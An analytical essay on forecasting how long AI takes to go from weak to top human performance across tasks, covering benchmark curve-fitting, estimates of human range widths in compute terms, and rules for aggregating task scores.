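No one is the best at everything, so "the top human level" in a domain could mean several things. Reaching it might require AI to match the median person on every task, a single excellent generalist, or the best specialist on each task.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, by giving both the same tests under the same conditions. They describe three hypothetical systems. The first scores below the median person on at least one of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some ordinary work. The second scores above the median on all ten. The third scores at the 99th percentile on all ten, so it matches almost anyone in the sample at anything.

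Few people are above the median on everything. If people's scores on the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The real share is higher because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5 (where 1 would mean that the scores always rise and fall together), one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, and about one in 100,000 would be at or above the 99th percentile on all ten. An AI system that matches the median person on every task is therefore more versatile than most people.

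Hendrycks and colleagues chose a standard closer to the excellent generalist. Full marks represent one highly proficient person who has mastered all ten abilities, and the paper explicitly rejects the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people as a standard. A company that can hire a different expert for each task has reason to use the best specialists as its standard instead.

The choice affects the crossing time mainly through the tasks that AI masters last. In the letters and live interpreting example, AI took 50 months to get from the evening student's letters at 10²² to the best interpreting at 10²⁷. If the best all-round translator interprets only as well as AI does at 10²⁶, AI would match that person's work after 40 months. If AI only had to interpret as well as the median professional, at perhaps 3 × 10²⁵, it would need 35 months.

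Burnell and colleagues considered asking AI to match the highest score in their sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Like a span from the first task to the last, a maximum also rises with the size of the sample. On a bell curve, the best of 10 people is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The 99th percentile stays at 2.3 however many people take the test. But one adult in a hundred scores higher than that, so it is far below the level of the best specialists. To compare AI with those specialists, a forecaster needs a record of their performance, such as the ratings of chess champions.

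The choice of comparison population matters as much as the choice of percentile. Morris and colleagues suggest either adults in general or experts in the task, and their worked example uses both. They estimate that in mathematics Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks in about the top 3% of experts, while in visual reasoning it ranks in the bottom 16% of people. If its mathematics were also compared with that of adults in general, it would rank higher, and the model's capabilities would look more uneven.

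## Placing each task's human range on the compute scale

The translation example used invented widths and positions. To measure real ones, a forecaster needs a test that both people and AI models have taken, and an estimate of each model's effective compute.

### From test scores to width and position

As compute grows, scores on a test usually follow an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Small models score close to nothing, then each OOM adds many points, and finally the scores level off near full marks. If x is the base-ten logarithm of effective compute, the curve is:

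score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

Here d is the point at which a model gets half marks, and a is the steepness of the curve. The curve is steep when the questions are about equally hard, because a model that can answer one needs little improvement to answer the rest, and it is shallower when the test mixes easy and hard questions. Ho and colleagues fitted the same curve to each of their benchmarks, with their capability number in place of x.

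Raw AI and human scores both need two corrections first. Guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for both by subtracting the guessing score from the raw score, then dividing by the difference between the highest possible score and the guessing score. If the highest possible score on a four-option test is 95%, a raw 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 64%.

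The forecaster then rearranges the formula to find the compute at which a model would match a given human score:

x = d + ln(score / (1 − score)) / a

Suppose that on a translation test d is 22.55 and a is 1.5, and that the evening student scores 30% and the best translators 90%. The formula gives 22.0 for the student and 24.0 for the translators, so the width is two OOMs and the position is 10²³, as before. A model scores 50% at 22.55, almost half an OOM below the position. The difficulty of a benchmark is therefore a poor substitute for the position of the human range, which also depends on how well people do.

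Small scoring errors matter most near the ends of the curve, where it is flat. A one-point error in the best translators' score would move the top of the range by 0.03 OOMs if they scored 50%, but by 0.3 to 0.5 OOMs, or three to five months, if they scored 98%. It's best to use a test hard enough for the best people to lose some marks.

The curve is also unreliable when all the models are weak. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them. Forecasters who make the same mistake will place the hardest tasks too high on the scale and exaggerate the stagger.

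One way to estimate the error is to hide the largest models' results and predict them with the curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) did this with models of 36 sizes, whose compute spanned five OOMs. It estimated each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size and the amount of training data. It then calculated how much compute an efficient training run would need to reach the same loss, and used that as x. For total scores on the large task collections BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, predictions one OOM ahead were off by six percentage points on average. On the translation curve, a six-point error moves an endpoint by about 0.2 OOMs if the human score is 50%, but by 0.4 to 0.7 OOMs if it is 90%.

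Epoch AI also extrapolated the BIG-Bench curve to a human-level score of 80%. Its central estimate was 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with about a 90% chance of reaching that score by 5 × 10²⁶. Going from the central estimate to the higher figure takes 0.9 orders of magnitude more compute, which adds nine months at the growth rate used here.

When developers keep the compute of recent models secret, as they often do, a forecaster can fit the curve to a capability index and convert the result to compute at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.39 points per OOM. That rate is also uncertain because it varies across the three model families used to estimate it. A width of two OOMs at the average rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.8 OOMs.

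### How wide human ranges are

Few tasks have both good human scores and enough models to fit a curve. A rougher method is to estimate how many standard deviations (SDs) of human performance AI gains with each OOM, and apply that rate to many tasks:

width = SDs between the weak and top human levels ÷ SDs gained per OOM

In his Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt estimated the rate by converting the exam percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into SDs and comparing them. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, the American college entrance test, by 1.2 on the law school test, and by 1.9 in advanced school calculus. On the two parts of the GRE, a test for graduate study, it was ahead by 1.0 and 1.4. He put the difference in effective compute between the models at 1 to 1.5 OOMs, which implies about one SD per OOM.

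The figure from OpenAI's reasoning models was similar. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on the AIME, a school mathematics competition, o1 did about one SD better than o1-preview, and o3 about one SD better than o1. OpenAI had said o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thought the step from o1-preview to o1 was probably about as large. He settled on 1.2 SDs per OOM, with very wide error bars. The evidence comes from only a few models, and each comparison depends on a guess about compute.

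At that rate, a range of four SDs, from roughly the 2nd percentile to the 98th, is 4 ÷ 1.2 = 3.3 OOMs wide. AI would take 2.8 years to cross it.

Greenblatt found a higher rate in Go. AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best between hours 15 and 40 of a training run. That is about 1.9 SDs for less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 SDs per OOM. But progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt thought the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM if the program couldn't search through possible moves while playing.

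His other comparison used brain size. People whose brains are one SD larger, about 12% by volume, score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. A tenfold increase in size is about 20 such steps, which suggests 6 SDs of IQ. If a tenfold increase in compute is split between a larger model and more training data, the figure falls to about 3. Greenblatt gave more weight to the record of past AI models, because he expected progress to follow that trend at first, but the brain comparison raised his estimate somewhat.

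A different argument from IQ also implies narrow human ranges. On an IQ test, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. AI scores on a typical benchmark rise from 10% to 90% over about one OOM. If the two are equivalent, one OOM is worth 50 IQ points, or 3.3 SDs. Six SDs of human IQ, from 55 to 145, would then cover only about two OOMs, compared with five at Greenblatt's rate.

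| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Width of a four-SD range | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams and contests, Greenblatt's choice | 1.2 | 3.3 OOMs | 2.8 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2 to 4 | 1.0 to 2.0 OOMs | 0.8 to 1.7 years |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 0.7 to 2.0 OOMs | 0.6 to 1.7 years |
| IQ questions and AI benchmarks | 3.3 | 1.2 OOMs | 1.0 year |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from jaggedness, meaning that AI masters some kinds of question long before others. The IQ argument starts from single questions, whereas Greenblatt used whole exams. An exam contains many kinds of question, so AI's total score climbs more slowly than its score on any one kind. The same is true of whole IQ tests. In Maxim Lott's TrackingAI project, which gives models IQ questions that aren't online, the best scores rose from about 90 in early 2024 to about 125 in 2026. That is 15 to 20 points a year,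 or roughly one SD per OOM, which is close to Greenblatt's rate.

The IQ argument is also weak where it compares average IQ questions with average benchmarks, because a question that separates people 50 IQ points apart may not take AI one OOM to master. A direct test would give the same unpublished questions to people and to a series of models. A plausible range for the rate is 25 to 100 IQ points per OOM, which would make the six SDs 0.9 to 3.6 OOMs wide.

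For tasks as varied as an exam, 1.2 SDs per OOM is the better choice because it comes from tests of that kind. A higher rate, which means a narrower range, suits a task with only one kind of question. A forecaster who divides an exam into parts should therefore give each part a narrower range than the whole exam. Otherwise the differences between parts are counted twice, in the width of each range and in the stagger between ranges.

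The rate may also vary within the range. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, going from an IQ of 85 to 100 isn't the same improvement as going from 115 to 130. Greenblatt suspected that using SDs predicts overly fast progress near the top of the human range, and thought it might be better to assume there that each OOM improves AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. In a profession of two million people, going from 1,000th place to first is about 1.6 SDs, which takes 1.3 OOMs at his usual rate. Under the rank assumption, it takes 2.3 OOMs, which adds ten months. This difference matters most for the tasks that AI masters last.

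### Where human ranges lie

The best-known early evidence on where tasks fall on the compute scale is *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2023), a series of forecasts that began in 2020, in the GPT-3 era. Finnveden took the scores of eight models from the paper that introduced GPT-3. He grouped the benchmarks into categories, such as translation and reading comprehension, and rescaled each score so that guessing counted as zero and his estimate of the maximum as one. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same amount of text, far more than the small ones needed, so model size was a misleading guide to the compute that efficient training would need. He therefore plotted the scores against loss, fitted straight lines and sigmoids, and converted loss into compute.

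Most categories improved at similar rates, but when he extended the curves, some reached high scores several orders of magnitude before others. GPT-3 was already good at completing paragraphs, but even the largest model had only just begun to improve on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another. ANLI was made by deliberately looking for questions that fooled language models. Tom Davidson later used the distances between these curves in his estimate for the whole economy.

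In 2020 Finnveden thought near-maximum scores on the benchmarks would probably take five or six OOMs more compute than GPT-3, assuming no improvement in methods. At 1.2 OOMs of effective compute a year, AI would have reached those scores in 2024 or 2025. That timing seems about right for at least one benchmark, since Ho and colleagues expected OpenAI's o1 and o3 to have little trouble with WinoGrande, a test of common sense.

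Finnveden checked the individual curves as larger models appeared. In 2022 Google published results for PaLM, which used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* found that scores for common sense and reading were on trend, those for the SuperGLUE language tests were above it, and those for paragraph completion and factual questions were below it. ANLI scores rose sharply, as expected at the start of a sigmoid. The average was on trend, which Finnveden considered slightly disappointing because methods had improved in the meantime.

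GPT-4 gave a similar result in 2023. It did better than predicted on school science questions, worse on WinoGrande and on a reading test that involved arithmetic, and as predicted on a test about everyday events. OpenAI had published scores for only four of the more than 20 benchmarks, so this was a weak test of the predictions. The averages were easier to predict than the separate tasks.

By then Finnveden had also changed the compute scale. Researchers at DeepMind had shown that developers were making their models too large for the amount of training data, so the same loss required less compute than he had assumed. This lowered his estimates of the compute needed for high scores, although no score had changed. On the new scale, he put an average of 90% about one OOM away and 95% about three. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take another 20 months.

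Epoch AI's 2023 study found the same contrast between averages and single tasks. Predictions for over half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks were off by less than 10%, but a minority were far worse, especially those for multiple-choice tasks. On some tasks, models showed no progress until they reached a certain size and then improved suddenly.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. A test's set-up could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, scores improved steadily in one study but not in another, which offered fewer answers to choose from.

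The 39% is probably too low for the present purpose, because Lourie and colleagues counted a sudden jump as irregular even when a sigmoid would fit it. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that several such jumps were smooth sigmoids once they included enough models, and that they could predict the jumps from weaker models' results. Still, any particular task may not have a well-defined position. If a curve fails to predict the results of models left out of the fit, it's better to place the task together with similar ones, or to leave its position very uncertain.

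Errors in position don't cancel out across a domain. They make the tasks look more spread out than they are. If the true positions have a standard deviation of 1 OOM and the measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.75, the measured positions will have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.75²) = 1.25 OOMs. A forecaster who knows the typical error can subtract it:

true spread = √(measured spread² − error²)

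This correction works for the standard deviation. The distance from the lowest position to the highest is harder to correct, because the tasks at the extremes often have the largest errors.

### When one compute scale is not enough

So far we have given each task a fixed position on one shared scale. Models do mostly improve at everything together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained nearly 80% of the variation in 77 models' scores, and three components explained about 97%.

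These figures support a single scale less strongly than they appear to. Two tasks can rank models identically even if AI masters one with five orders of magnitude less compute than the other. The rankings can also stay identical when a new training method shifts one task's position on the compute scale.

Model families differ in how much capability they gain from the same increase in compute. In Ruan and colleagues' data, one OOM raised the general component by 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family but by only 0.17 in the older Pythia family. A human range that is two OOMs wide for Llama 2 would therefore be about six OOMs wide for Pythia. To compare families, Ruan and colleagues choose a reference family and estimate how much compute it would need to match each model. Using loss instead of compute also helps, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), loss tracks capability reliably only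 when the training data stay the same.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, causes a larger problem because it helps much more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more ordinary training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which had learned to reason at length before answering. GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a test of PhD-level science. Across the science and mathematics tests, it would typically have needed around ten times as much, although estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing.

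A tenfold gain moves a task down the scale by one OOM. If mathematics moves and writing doesn't, the distance between them changes by one OOM, or ten months. The stagger grows if mathematics was already the earlier task and shrinks if it was the later one. In the data, reasoning models lie well above the old curve for mathematics but close to it for writing. A forecaster can allow for this by adding a term to the curve:

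score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(x + r − d)))

Here r is the extra gain on this task, in OOMs, for models that use the new method, and zero for the others. Some of the gain comes from letting a model think longer when it answers, so all the reasoning models should have the same thinking budget. Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the training and half to the extra thinking.

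The gain can also keep growing. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on a general index, on the length of software tasks they could complete, and in mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts at unusual programming problems and no outside tools, though the data from before reasoning models covered only about a year. A task on which progress speeds up like this needs its own growth rate. If methods specific to one task add 0.6 OOMs a year to the usual 1.2, AI crosses a two-OOM range in 13 months instead of 20.

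Developers can also optimize for particular tests. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks for which leading developers had reported scores with ones for which they hadn't. Models appeared 0.12 points (about 0.3 OOMs) more capable on the first group, but a difference that small could easily have been chance. So there is little sign that developers distort benchmarks in general, though they may still distort particular ones. If a model improves on a public test but not on new questions of the same kind, its public score may be distorted, and the forecaster should use the new questions. If it improves on both, the task really has moved on the compute scale, and the curve needs a separate term for that developer's models.

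Finally, distances on the scale depend on how fast methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by 1.76 OOMs a year, compared with about 0.5 for the threefold gain assumed here. Suppose AI reaches the top of the human range on one task in 2023 and on another in 2025. Raw compute grows by 1.4 OOMs in those two years, and adding the improvement in methods puts the two tops 2.4 OOMs apart with the threefold gain and 4.9 OOMs apart with the paper's estimate.

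The difference disappears if the forecaster uses the same rate to place the tasks and to convert OOMs to years. Dividing 2.4 OOMs by 1.2 a year gives two years, and dividing 4.9 by 2.5 gives about the same. But placing the tasks with MIRI's figure of 2.5 and then dividing by 1.2 would give about four years, twice the true interval.

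## Combining the tasks into one crossing time

A forecaster who has a width and a position for every task still needs an *aggregation rule*, which turns levels on many tasks into one score for the domain. For the same tasks and AI systems, some rules give a crossing time of one year and others give more than four years.

### Five tasks and six rules

Suppose a reporter's job consists of proofreading, summarising documents, writing news stories, checking facts and interviewing. AI enters the human ranges of these tasks at 24, 24.5, 25, 26 and 27 on the log-compute scale, where 24 stands for 10²⁴ operations. Each range is two OOMs wide, so AI finishes crossing them at 26, 26.5, 27, 28 and 29. (These are invented figures. Effective compute again grows by 1.2 OOMs a year.)

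If x is the logarithm of effective compute and aᵢ is the bottom of task i's range, AI's score on that task is:

qᵢ = (x − aᵢ) / 2

A score of 0 means AI matches a weak human, and a score of 1 means it matches the best human. At 26, for example, AI scores 1 on proofreading, 0.75 on summarising, 0.5 on news stories, 0 on fact-checking and −0.5 on interviewing. Some rules use these *uncapped* scores, which can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Others use *capped* scores, which stop at 0 and 1, so AI gets no credit for being better than the best people.

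| Rule | Start | End | Span | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task entered to last task completed | 24 | 29 | 5 OOMs | 4.2 years |
| Capped average, 10% to 90% | 24.75 | 28 | 3.25 OOMs | 2.7 years |
| Share of tasks completed, 20% to 100% | 26 | 29 | 3 OOMs | 2.5 years |
| Uncapped average, 0 to 1 | 25.3 | 27.3 | 2 OOMs | 1.7 years |
| Weakest task, 0 to 1 | 27 | 29 | 2 OOMs | 1.7 years |
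| Best task, 0 to 1 | 24 | 26 | 2 OOMs | 1.7 years |

The five OOMs in the top row are the width of two plus the stagger of three.

The capped average reaches 10% at 24.75, when AI scores 0.375 on proofreading, 0.125 on summarising and nothing on the rest, for a total of 0.5 out of 5. It reaches 90% at 28, when AI is halfway through interviewing and has mastered every other task. Hendrycks and colleagues' total for ten abilities is also a capped average, because no ability can earn more than ten marks.

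The share of tasks completed is 20% when AI masters proofreading and 100% when it masters interviewing. If all five ranges are equally wide, their width doesn't affect the time between these two points. If the ranges coincided, the share would jump from 0% to 100% at once, even though AI would have spent 20 months crossing them. This rule therefore measures only the stagger between the ranges. Davidson's interval, from 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, is this kind of measure.

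The uncapped average reaches 0 at 25.3, which is the average of the five starting points. It reaches 1 at 27.3, and at that point AI scores 1.65 on proofreading but 0.15 on interviewing. Under this rule, AI counts as matching the best reporters when it is only slightly better than a novice at interviewing.

Measuring from 10% to 90% shortens every crossing, so the capped average's 3.25 OOMs should be compared with the 1.6 OOMs that a single task takes between the same endpoints, not with the single task's full two OOMs. The stagger between tasks therefore doubles the capped average's crossing time. Measured from the first mark to the last, the capped average takes five OOMs, the same as the rule in the top row.

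### When stagger makes the crossing longer

Stagger lengthens the crossing when one task can start it and another can finish it. This clearly happens under the rule in the top row, and it also happens with a capped average, because better proofreading adds nothing to the score after 26. The early tasks account for the first part of the rise and the late tasks for the last part.

With an uncapped average, proofreading keeps adding to the total as long as it improves, and its surplus offsets the deficit in interviewing. Each task gains half a point per OOM wherever its range lies, so the average does too. With the weakest-task rule, the surplus in proofreading can't offset the deficit in interviewing, but the crossing is still short because interviewing determines both when it starts and when it ends.

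Suppose interviewing is much harder, and its range begins at 30 instead of 27. The crossing from the first task entered to the last completed then takes 6.7 years instead of 4.2, and the capped average takes 5.2 years instead of 2.7. The uncapped average and the weakest task still take 1.7 years each, but the uncapped average starts six months later and the weakest task starts two and a half years later.

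These results are nearly as simple when the widths differ. If task i has width wᵢ, its uncapped score rises by 1/wᵢ for each OOM, so the uncapped average takes:

span = 1 / average(1/wᵢ)

For two tasks with widths of one and three OOMs, the span is 1.5 OOMs, however far apart the tasks are. Under the weakest-task rule, the span runs from the highest bottom to the highest top, max(bᵢ) − max(aᵢ). It can't be longer than the width of the task AI completes last, because that task's bottom is no higher than the highest bottom.

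Under a weakest-task rule at both ends, the crossing starts when AI has reached the human median on all ten faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, and ends when it has reached the 99th percentile on all ten. The distance is 2.3 SDs, which at Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM is 1.9 OOMs, or 1.6 years. The time is the same even if AI reaches the median on some faculties a decade before others, provided that all ten improve at the same rate.

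A commentator can easily use one rule for the start of the crossing and another for the end without noticing. They might date the start to when AI seems about as good as a novice reporter overall, and the end to when it is at least as good as the best reporters at every task. In the example, the uncapped average reaches novice level at 25.3, and the weakest task reaches the level of the best reporters at 29. The crossing then takes 3.7 OOMs, or 3.1 years, nearly twice as long as when either rule is used at both ends.

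### Averaging percentiles

Forecasters often describe AI's level as a percentile of human performance and average the percentiles across tasks. If skill follows a bell curve, this average has a simple formula.

Let h be the SD of human skill on a task, in OOMs of compute. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, h is 1/1.2, or 0.83 OOMs. Let x be AI's compute and m the compute at which AI matches the median person on the task, both in OOMs. AI's percentile is then Φ((x − m)/h), where Φ converts a number of SDs above the median into the share of people below that level.

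Now suppose the tasks' positions also follow a bell curve, with SD s. The average percentile is the chance that AI does better than a randomly chosen person on a randomly chosen task. The compute needed to match that person is the position of the task plus or minus the person's distance from the median. These two quantities vary independently, so their variances add up, and the total has an SD of √(h² + s²). On a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2.56 SDs apart. Therefore:

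span from 10% to 90% = 2.56 · √(h² + s²)

The span is 2.1 OOMs with no stagger and 4.4 OOMs with an s of 1.5 OOMs. For comparison, the last column of the table uses the percentile endpoints described earlier, with ranges from the 10th to the 90th percentile of people.

| Spread of positions, s | Average percentile, 10% to 90% | Crossing time | Crossing time from 10% of tasks entered to 90% completed |
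|---|---|---|---|
| 0 OOMs | 2.1 OOMs | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 0.5 OOMs | 2.5 OOMs | 2.1 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 OOM | 3.3 OOMs | 2.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 1.5 OOMs | 4.4 OOMs | 3.7 years | 5.0 years |
| 2 OOMs | 5.6 OOMs | 4.6 years | 6.0 years |

Because the formula adds squares, a small stagger has little effect on the crossing time, but a large one becomes the biggest factor. An s of 0.5 OOMs lengthens the crossing by only 17%. At 1.5 OOMs, the crossing would take 3.8 OOMs even if everyone had the same skill.

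The average percentile is a lenient standard for when a crossing ends. If s is 1.5 OOMs, an AI whose average percentile has reached 90 is still worse than the median person on about 7% of tasks.

Percentiles behave like capped scores, since a system that is slightly better than everyone and one that is vastly better both rank at the top. A forecaster can avoid this by averaging scores in SDs instead. Without a cap, that average takes 2.1 OOMs to rise by 2.56 SDs, regardless of the stagger. Morris and colleagues also use SDs, but cap scores at three SDs above and below the human mean. In their example, which covers mathematics and visual reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 0.49 SDs above the human mean and Gemini 3 Pro averages 1.38 above it. Visual reasoning, the weaker task for both models, rises from 1.02 SDs below the human mean to 0.47 above it. Morris and colleagues use the lowest scores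 to decide how close a system is to AGI, and measure unevenness separately.

### Rules between an average and a minimum

An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses in full, and a minimum doesn't let them do so at all. Economists have a formula that covers both and everything in between, called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With equal weights, it is:

domain score = (average of qᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

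An exponent p of 1 gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean (the nth root of n scores multiplied together), and as p goes towards minus infinity the result approaches the lowest score.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) uses this formula to combine the tasks of an occupation. It describes the formula by its elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − p), which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the model, if the elasticity is above 1, workers spend most of their time on the tasks they do best. If it is below 1, they spend more time on the tasks they do worst, because those tasks limit what the others can contribute.

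With an exponent of −0.5, which is an elasticity of two thirds, the formula replaces each score with 1 divided by its square root, averages the results, and converts the average back to a score. Just after AI enters the range for interviewing, at 27.015, it scores 0.0077 on interviewing, 0.51 on fact-checking and 1 on the rest. The five converted scores are 11.4, 1.4, 1, 1 and 1. Their average is 3.16, which gives a domain score of 1/3.16², or 10%. The domain reaches 90% at 28.24, when AI scores 0.62 on interviewing. The whole crossing takes 1.2 OOMs, or about a year.

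| Exponent | Elasticity | 10% reached | 90% reached | Span | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (capped average) | infinite | 24.75 | 28.0 | 3.25 OOMs | 2.7 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 25.1 | 28.1 | 3.0 OOMs | 2.5 years |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 1 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 1.2 OOMs | 1.0 year |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 1.2 OOMs | 1.0 year |
| −4 | 0.2 | 27.1 | 28.4 | 1.3 OOMs | 1.1 years |
| Minus infinity (weakest task) | 0 | 27.2 | 28.8 | 1.6 OOMs | 1.3 years |

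With an exponent of 0 or less, the domain score stays at zero until AI enters the last range, two and a half years after it entered the first. The domain score then rises faster than the score on any single task, which takes 1.6 OOMs to go from 10% to 90%. By then AI is good at almost every other task, so a little skill at interviewing is enough to raise the whole score.

The same thing happens with measured scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applied this family of rules to the scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities. It puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, one point above the published total.

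| Exponent | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5 scores so low in the bottom rows because it got no marks for storing long-term memories. A geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so Fourati replaced the zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number ten times smaller would reduce GPT-5's 16% to about 13%.

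Fourati also imagined a successor that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise identical to GPT-5. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but with an exponent of −0.5, the total would rise from 0% to a little over 50%. Tracked over time, that total would stay at 0% for years and then jump, though only one ability had changed.

Fourati proposes averaging the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. As support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles. This is weak evidence, because the two percentages are on different scales and the test covers only part of what the ten abilities cover. For a crossing time, it's better to choose one exponent and explain the choice, because averaging over exponents makes it hard to tell what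 the start and end of the crossing mean.

### Multiplying the scores

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of parts, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, used this example to introduce a rule for work in which a mistake on any task can ruin the product. Leaving aside machinery and the scale of production, output is proportional to:

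q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Here q is the average share of the product's value that survives when a particular worker does the task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5% off the value. Multiplying the q values of five tasks at 0.9 each gives 0.59, whereas their average is 0.9. Kremer also assumed that more workers can't make up for lower skill, so a restaurant can't replace a good chef with two mediocre ones.

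Under this rule, progress on one task raises the product more when the scores on the other tasks are higher. Raising interviewing from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the product if all the other scores are 1, but only 0.006 if they are all 0.5. In the five-task example, the product rises from 10% at 27.3 to 90% at 28.8, a span of 1.5 OOMs, or 1.2 years.

That calculation assigns zero value to the bottom of the human range, which is too low for most jobs. Suppose instead that a novice does each task acceptably half the time and the best people do so 95% of the time. A novice then gets all five tasks right 3% of the time, and the best people 77%. If AI's reliability on each task rises in a straight line through these two levels, up to 100%, AI matches the novice at 25.6 and the best people at 28.2. The crossing then takes 2.6 OOMs, or 2.2 years, instead of 1.5 OOMs. The crossing starts much earlier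 because AI's reliable proofreading makes up for interviews that are worse than a novice's. Before multiplying task scores or combining them with a CES formula, a forecaster should therefore decide what level of performance on each task is worth nothing.

### The soft minimum

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a different rule to model how AI systems answer test questions that need several abilities. Their rule is a soft minimum:

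soft minimum = −(1/τ) · ln(average of e^(−τqᵢ))

They call τ the temperature. The result approaches the ordinary average as τ nears zero and the lowest score as τ rises. They define q as the difference between a system's ability and the ability the question requires, which can be positive or negative, so their scores are uncapped.

When scores are uncapped, a partial bottleneck delays the crossing without changing its length, because raising every score by 0.1 also raises the soft minimum by exactly 0.1. In the five-task example, the crossing takes two OOMs at any temperature. It starts at 25.3 for the ordinary average, 25.6 at a temperature of 1, 26.4 at a temperature of 5, and 27 for the true minimum.

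Prunty and colleagues chose a temperature of 1 by testing five values on 20 simulated systems with known abilities. The mean correlation between true and estimated abilities was 0.79 with plain averaging and 0.84 at a temperature of 1. But they used the same rule to simulate the systems and to analyse them, so the test shows that their method can recover abilities if tasks follow that rule. They left it to future research to find out whether real tasks do.

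They used a CES formula with an exponent of 0 for a separate purpose, rating how well six AI systems suited 18 kinds of work. When they varied the exponent and the weights, an average of nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the best system for 17 of the 18 kinds of work. So the choice of rule matters little for ranking these systems, even though it can change a crossing time by years. A rule's success at ranking systems is therefore no evidence that it gives the right crossing time.

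### Can strength in one skill make up for weakness in another?

The best argument for a rule that allows some substitution is that developers and users already work around AI's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". A model that can't store long-term memories can keep a whole codebase in its working memory, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up with a search engine. Prunty and colleagues mention software that tracks where objects are so that the model doesn't have to remember. People similarly make up for a poor memory by planning carefully.

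Workarounds have limits. Hendrycks and colleagues say that relying on working memory is inefficient and breaks down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts ultimately limit its power. This fits awkwardly with their total score, a plain average in which high scores offset low ones. Prunty and colleagues give the example of someone with excellent spatial reasoning who still can't drive safely to work because they have never learned the movements needed.

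*GUIDE* (2025), a paper on automated advice for researchers, summarises a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues of 17 models and 14 capabilities. That study also found that when a task needed several capabilities at once, the weakest one limited performance. This supports a low exponent for skills that a single answer needs together. It is weaker evidence about separate tasks in the same job, such as a reporter's proofreading and interviewing, because they can be done at different times.

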